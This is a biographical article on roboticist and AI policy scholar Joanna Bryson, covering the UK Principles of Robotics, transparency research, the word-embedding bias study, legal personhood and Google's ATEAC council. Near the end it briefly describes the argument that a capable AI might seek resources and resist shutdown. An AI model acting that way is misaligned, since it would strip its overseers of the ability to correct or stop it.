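
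| Rule, in brief | Reasoning behind it |
|---|---|
| Do not design robots as weapons, except for national security | Most participants leaned towards pacifism, but armies already used armed robots, and a rule that everyone knew to be false would have carried little weight |
| Design and operate robots to obey existing law, including privacy law | People are the responsible agents; a household robot may record family life and send the data elsewhere |
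| Make robots safe and secure, like other products | A manufacturer should have the same liability as the maker of a car; the group deleted a phrase that would have allowed robots to have "self-defence" features |
| Do not use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users | A company could claim that a robot toy has needs, and charge an attached owner to meet them |
| Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot | An injured person needs somewhere to start, such as a register like the one for cars |

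The first three principles replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which address robots as if they were people and tell them not to harm humans, to obey humans and to protect themselves. The British group addressed designers, sellers and users instead.

The fourth rule was the hardest to word. Some roboticists objected that a companion robot has to deceive lonely people in order to comfort them. Bryson doubted that deception was necessary, since people become deeply attached to fictional characters without believing in them, and said experiments could settle the question. Others objected that robots might one day be more than ordinary machines. Bryson answered that an AI system is by definition an artefact, which is true but does not settle whether an artefact could suffer. She accepts in the same article that building suffering into a robot might be feasible, and compares doing so to fitting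 a car with faulty brakes.

In April 2016, Bryson helped organise a workshop that reviewed the Principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the participants voted on 14 possible amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine. The participants also agreed unanimously that the Principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process.

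### Was it the first national policy?

The short biographies that Bryson collected in *Biographies* in 2020 variously describe the Principles as "the first national-level AI ethics policy" and the first such "soft policy". The word "soft" matters because Boden and colleagues wrote that they intended the rules as a contribution to debate rather than as "hard-and-fast laws", and no parliament or ministry enacted them.

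In a blog post, Bryson (2016) admitted that she herself had been unsure whether the Principles, a web page agreed by a group of experts, were policy. She decided that anything that guides action is policy, so the Principles count to the extent that governments, reviewers and companies follow them, as some did. BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, appeared that month and listed deception and anthropomorphism as hazards. Bryson attended a few of the drafting meetings as an observer and gives Winfield much of the credit for keeping the Principles in view.

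South Korea has a rival claim, because its commerce ministry had earlier announced plans for a Robot Ethics Charter. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described the charter as possibly the first government-backed ethical code for robots. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) then defined such a charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. Article 18 allowed the government to enact one, and Article 5 required the government's five-year plans to cover how to put it into practice.

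The Act authorised a charter but did not contain one, and South Korea does not appear to have officially issued AI ethics principles until 2018. The British Principles may therefore be the first full set published by a national public body. Calling them the first national policy is an overstatement, especially under Bryson's own broad definition of policy, because a law that sets out what a government must plan for certainly guides action.

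### Showing people what a robot is doing

Under the fourth principle, a robot's machine nature should be transparent, but the principle does not specify how to achieve this. Two of Bryson's doctoral students at Bath worked on the problem, Robert Wortham from 2014 to 2018 and Andreas Theodorou from 2015 to 2019. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection*, they and Bryson defined transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. They also built an editor that displays an agent's plan as it runs. Bryson's earlier engineering helped because a POSH plan is already a readable hierarchy of priorities, and software can highlight whichever part is in control.

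In *Improving robot transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested the display of the robot's goals and decisions on people who knew nothing about the robot. Some watched a video of the robot online and others watched it in person, and in each setting only some could see the display. Those who saw it understood the robot's behaviour substantially better. In one condition, however, they also had a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking". This complicates the hope, which goes back to the 1998 paper, that experience of real AI will stop people from seeing it as human.

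In his thesis, *Using other minds*, Wortham also had the robot describe its internal state aloud, and gave it a simple bee-like cover to see how its appearance affected people's judgements. Both the spoken and the visual reports significantly improved observers' understanding of what the robot could do and what it was for.

Bath later hosted a national doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI (ART-AI), funded from 2019 to 2027. In her 2020 CV, Bryson writes that the centre "derives from my research programme" and that she arranged many of its partners, including Microsoft, the Church of England and the UK's financial regulator. The centre's subject matches her group's work, but she is the only source for this account of its origin. Eamonn O'Neill led the grant, worth about £10 million with contributions from the university and partners, and Bryson was responsible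 for outreach.

### Princeton and the biases in language

Bryson spent 2015–16 on sabbatical as a visiting fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, working on a project about public goods and AI. She remained an affiliate until July 2018 while working remotely for Bath at 40% of full time. At Princeton she worked with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Aylin Caliskan, a postdoctoral researcher. In 2017 the three published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* in *Science*.

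The study concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which words appear, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), the team used an embedding trained on 840 billion words of text.

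Psychologists had long used the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan devised an equivalent for text, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces reaction times with cosines. To compare flowers (X) and insects (Y), it first gives each word w a score for how much closer it is to a set of pleasant words (A) than to a set of unpleasant words (B):

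s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size, d, is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the words in both:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The study found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, close to the maximum of 2. To use invented scores as an example, if flowers averaged 0.12 and insects −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10, then d = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. To check that the result was not due to chance, the team reshuffled the words between the two groups and counted how often a difference as large appeared.

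A preference for flowers is harmless, but the same method also found that European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. The team also measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in each. The embedding therefore encoded facts about the labour market in the same way as prejudices, and a program cannot determine from the numbers alone which of the two it should act on.

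*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) says the results consistently replicate known human biases. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the word embedding test mixes biases people would openly state with those they would not, so it is not a pure counterpart of the psychological test. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that studies of this kind usually rely on short word lists and many lack neutral words for comparison. These are good reasons to be cautious about the size of any single effect.

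Unlike the embeddings of 2017, current language models do not give a word the same numbers in every sentence, but they can still form biased associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai and colleagues found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models that developers had trained to avoid expressing such bias.

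### Against legal personhood

Bryson extended her argument about responsibility to law when the European Parliament took up the regulation of robots. Prescott and Szollosy write that the recommendations backed by its legal affairs committee in early 2017 could have led to a new category of "electronic persons" for some autonomous robots. Bryson put other work aside to write a reply, *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. It appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

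They accept that the law could do this, since a legal person is anything to which the law gives its own rights and duties, and companies have long been legal persons. But they dispute that the comparison with companies supports the proposal. A company contains people, and its legal personality works tolerably well because courts can hold some of them to account. A purely synthetic person, which Bryson calls "the ultimate shell company", would contain nobody. It could not mind being punished, and its owners could give it the liability for a harm while keeping the profits.

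Lawmakers can require insurance for robots without making them legal persons, as they do for cars. This answers one possible argument for personhood, which is that a robot with legal personhood could carry insurance to pay victims when nobody can tell whether the designer, the owner or the user caused an accident. Such uncertainty is a real problem with machines that learn after their sale. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also considered whether personhood might protect the robot itself. They judged any moral interest in protecting it to be highly precarious, and concluded that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable for violating other people's rights outweighed it.

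## The Hertie School, advisory roles and honours

Bryson gave a talk at the Hertie School in August 2019 on regional, national and transnational regulation of AI, and joined its faculty in February 2020. According to Bryson (2025), in *About Joanna*, the school hired her as one of the founding professors of its Centre for Digital Governance. She teaches public policy students there, having previously taught programming and intelligent control to computer scientists at Bath.

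She first taught her main course, on the governance and politics of AI, with Slava Jankin, and has taught it alone since autumn 2021. Another course, on individual and collective intelligence, includes the biology from her earlier research. She also kept up some experimental work. An AXA Research Fund grant that ran until 2023 paid for a postdoctoral researcher and two robots, and in 2024 she and her colleagues published a pilot study on transparency in humanoid robots.

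### Competition, regulation and sovereignty

In 2021 and 2022 Bryson taught a project course on market dominance in digital sectors with Helena Malikova, who worked in the European Commission's competition department. The two also wrote *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), about the claim that AI had become a contest between the United States and China in which everyone else had to take sides. They accepted that some of the security concerns were genuine, but when they compared the claim with data on patents and companies' market value, they found little evidence for such an extreme split. They also worried that talk of a race would give companies and politicians an excuse to block regulation.

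That worry doesn't depend on the numbers, since people can use a race as an argument against regulation whether or not the race is real. The numbers are weaker evidence now because they predate ChatGPT and because patent counts are a poor guide to who can train the most capable models.

Malikova was also one of Bryson's six co-authors on *Spamming the regulator* (2024), which explores a possible new lobbying strategy in EU competition cases. A competition authority has limited staff and must meet deadlines, so a company might gain by sending it more material than it can properly read.

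Bryson has generally supported the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. In 2022 she and Meeri Haataja published an article on how to make it "even better". Haataja runs Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance tools and stood to gain from the law, and Bryson has sat on its advisory board since 2022. In January 2024, when it looked as if Germany might block the Act, Bryson signed a letter asking it not to. She notes in her 2025 CV that she was the only individual signatory whom the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* named. Germany did back the Act, but there is no way to tell how much the letter influenced that decision.

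More recently, Bryson has been concerned about dependence on the companies that supply AI. She was due to speak on 25 September 2026 to Max Planck Law, a network of German legal research institutes, which announced the talk as *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*. According to the summary, careless use of AI has lowered quality and created dependencies that transfer power. The talk would cover how courts and governments can best use AI systems, which "express capital and existing human culture, not personality".

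Part of this is familiar from the 2017 study of word embeddings and from Bryson's long-standing warnings against treating machines as persons. The emphasis on sovereignty is newer, as she had mostly written about who should answer for a machine's actions. A government that runs its services on another country's AI has a further problem, because it may know which company is responsible and still be unable to do without it.

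### Seats on boards and committees

Bryson's most prominent formal advisory role was with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of governments set up in 2020 to help put AI principles into practice. Germany chose her as one of its first nine experts, months after she moved to Berlin. She served from July 2020 to July 2023, helped found the working group on responsible AI, and co-chaired its subcommittee on governance from January 2021.

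Bryson joined the initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineering association, in April 2016. She then went to a symposium in The Hague which, she wrote in her 2020 CV, "got me roped into being a chair". Until 2019 she co-chaired the committee on affective computing, which deals with machines that detect or imitate emotion. The subject was close to the concern about emotional deception in the Principles of Robotics. She helped write *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a long set of recommendations by many contributors that includes a section based on the committee's work.

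Bryson served on the AI and society council of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) from 2018 to 2022 and on the steering committee of the Swiss national research programme on digital transformation from 2018 to 2020. Since 2023 she has belonged to UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI group and to a group of experts on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament office runs with a Stockholm research institute.

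Bryson lists herself as an affiliated expert of the Israel Public Policy Institute since 2023 and adds that by January 2025 it had not asked her to do anything.

### Reports and evidence

In 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, commissioned a 30-page paper from Bryson on how AI and autonomous systems affect society. She delivered it that May, but it was still under embargo in March 2019. Most readers would have seen its argument in a book chapter she based on it, *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019). The OECD also invited her to speak at its conferences in 2016 and 2017, before it adopted its AI principles in 2019. She was therefore among the experts it consulted in those years, though this doesn't show that any particular principle came from her.

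In September 2017 Bryson spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both houses of the British Parliament with no official powers. Later that year she submitted five pages of written evidence, on behalf of her department at Bath, to a formal inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In September 2021 she testified to the European Parliament's consumer protection committee on automated decision-making. A year later she wrote a four-page guide to AI regulation for Belgian and Flemish policymakers.

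### Talks to officials

Many of Bryson's talks to officials were about how to make AI that regulators can inspect. In May 2019 she gave one, "Regulating AI to Be Regulatable", to British officials at the Cabinet Office. In July she gave a talk with the same title at the US Federal Reserve Board in Washington, where she was the only invited speaker at a meeting of several financial regulators. The topic suited financial regulators, who already expect banks to keep records and explain their decisions.

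In February 2019, Bryson gave the opening keynote at a conference at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. In July 2020 she gave another keynote to the committee considering a treaty on AI. The Council adopted such a treaty in 2024. She was still advising the Council in May 2025, when its Commissioner for Human Rights brought together 12 experts on AI.

Her UN work included a workshop on military AI in New York in August 2019 and private meetings with senior officials. One of these meetings, in April 2019, was supposed to be about human control and AI, but she says they mostly discussed social media. In August 2024 she advised the Secretary-General's technology envoy on the agenda of the UN's advisory body on AI.

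An invitation is evidence that officials wanted to hear from Bryson, but not that they followed her recommendations. At a 2022 meeting on migration policy, she gave "an unequivocal 'no'" to the question of whether blockchain was a solution. The next speaker agreed, but Bryson says her answer was left out of the official summary.

In a few cases there is something more definite to go on:

| What Bryson did | What followed | How strong the link is |
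|---|---|---|
| Co-wrote the 2017 *Science* paper on bias in language | Google announced in December 2018 that it had reduced gender bias in Google Translate | Fairly strong: by her account, Google used an example from the paper; but this is a change to a product, not a policy |
| Same paper | A UK parliamentary briefing on AI and automation cited it | Shows that the research reached Parliament, not that it changed a law |
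| Spoke at a Red Cross round table on autonomous weapons in August 2017 | The Red Cross published a report from the meeting in April 2018 | She was one of many participants |
| Spoke at a round table for Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, in November 2017 | Clegg gave a speech on AI later that month | She writes that the meeting informed the speech; he was no longer in government |

The clearest effect thus came from a piece of research and was on a company's product, partly because influence on legislation is hard to trace. Dozens of experts may tell a committee much the same thing, and its members seldom record who persuaded them.

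### Google's external council

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on drone imaging for the US military. By her own account, Bryson was appointed to the company's new Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) that December. Google announced the council publicly on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). According to the University of Bath's *Joanna Bryson joins new Google AI ethics advisory council*, the council would meet four times that year and Google would publish a report of the discussions. The council had no power over the company, and Bryson lists her seat as unpaid.

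ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* lists the board's eight members as Bryson, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist De Kai, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the former diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James.

The controversy was over the last two. Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* describes her as a contentious choice so soon after the drone protests. James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, provoked the most outrage. A group called Googlers Against Transphobia started a petition for her removal. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the group called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant"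 and argued that her views conflicted with the aim of putting justice before profit in AI.

Acquisti resigned on 30 March, and thousands of employees were backing the petition from 1 April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. People now pressed the other members to leave too. When someone on Twitter asked Bryson why she would serve with James, she replied: "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." She told The Register (2019) that she was staying because she did not think "bullying and shunning" solved anything, and that she would try to change James's mind if they were in the same meetings.

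Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying only that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Bryson was angrier with Google than with the protesters. She had been waiting to see whether the company would defend a difficult decision or correct it. She had not believed those who told her it would simply give up, and wrote on Twitter, "I was wrong, and the people who called me naive were right."

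Bryson (2019) gave a fuller account of what she thought the council could have done in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. At the first meeting, the members were to spend a whole day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, testing the company's draft policy on face recognition. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, laughter or the way they use a pen on a tablet. The people she spoke to at Google seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. She believed that everyone, including the communities the protesters wanted to protect, would be less safe without the meeting.

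Bryson also objected to the common description of ATEAC as an ethics board. By her account, Google wanted people who knew things it did not, came from very different backgrounds, and would criticise it bluntly but still listen to one another. On that view, leaving out everyone the staff found objectionable would have defeated the purpose. She admits she was too busy to look closely at the list of members when it arrived. Once the row began, she spoke to each member she did not know, or to someone in that member's field.

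Bryson's defence is reasonable if the council was only a source of criticism. The employees saw a seat on it as an endorsement, and Bryson's own account of an exchange with Google supports them. Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting* reports that she had asked Google about its right-leaning associations, and the company had replied that it needed diversity to be convincing to society broadly, including the Republican Party. So Google wanted James at least partly for her credibility with conservatives, which is hard to reconcile with insisting that her presence meant nothing.

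Bryson has not changed her mind. In a postscript of August 2024, she pointed out that Burns had since become head of the CIA. She also quoted an account of Trump's allies criticising James's leadership of Heritage, and noted that Heritage had produced Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, under James's successor. She seems to mean that the protesters had targeted a comparatively moderate figure. In her 2025 CV she writes that Google dismantled the council "after outcry over the excessive diversity of its membership".

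### AI safety researchers and existential risk

Bryson has worked with people who worry about AI much more than she does. In February 2017 she took part in an Oxford workshop on how bad actors might use AI. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose 26 authors included Miles Brundage, the lead author, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. The report covered ways people could misuse AI, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda, which fitted well with her view that the danger comes from people. She also sat on the committee for Brundage's doctorate at Arizona State University (completed in 2019). In July 2018 she spoke in the British Parliament on AI and future generations, alongside Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made existential risk from AI widely known.

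Bryson thinks people who fear a future superintelligence are describing something that already exists. At a 2013 conference, she gave a talk called "We're Already Succeeding (& It's Already Scary / Wonderful)" on a panel about what would happen if AI succeeded, chaired by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the 2019 chapter based on her OECD paper, she argues that human society can fairly be described as a system that keeps improving its own intelligence, and that it has done this for thousands of years with writing and other technology. So she sees the remedy as better government of people and companies. This continues the argument she made with Kime in 1998 that a machine has no reason to share the human desire for power.

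Bostrom and Russell answer that a machine would not need such a desire. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder after being switched off, so a capable system might seek resources and resist shutdown as a means to its goal. Legal responsibility would give its developers a reason to be careful, but it would not help once nobody could stop the system.

Bryson offered a partial reply in a 2014 Oxford talk, "Containing the Intelligence Explosion: The Role of Transparency", arguing that people have a better chance of correcting a system in time if they can see what it is doing. This works well for the agents she used to build, which had readable POSH plans. It is much harder with a large neural network, which learns its behaviour in training and has no such plan. Her position on existential risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers can make these systems transparent,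 or will agree not to use the ones they can't.

### Honours

Bryson's CVs give the basis for each of her main honours:

| Honour | Date | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| CogX award, from a British AI festival | June 2017 | Outstanding contribution to AI ethics |
| AXA Research Fund award | October 2017 | Research on responsible AI; one of three recipients worldwide, each of whom received €250,000 |
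| Visiting professorship in gender studies, Bielefeld University | November 2017 | An annual appointment; she lectured on machine bias and on AI ethics as a feminist issue |
| Whidden Lectureship, McMaster University, Canada | February–March 2018 | A lecture series that the university awards to one interdisciplinary researcher a year |
| Honorary doctorate, UCLouvain, Belgium | February 2025 | Contributions to transparency and accountability in AI and robotics |
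| Frontiers of Science Award, International Congress of Basic Science | June 2025 | The 2017 *Science* paper, with Caliskan and Narayanan |

The AXA award was a research grant that paid for the robots and the postdoctoral researcher mentioned above. The first four honours came within a year of the April 2017 *Science* paper. The paper is not among the stated reasons for them, but it probably helped. She gave a lecture on why machines pick up human bias, "We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True", at both Bielefeld and McMaster.
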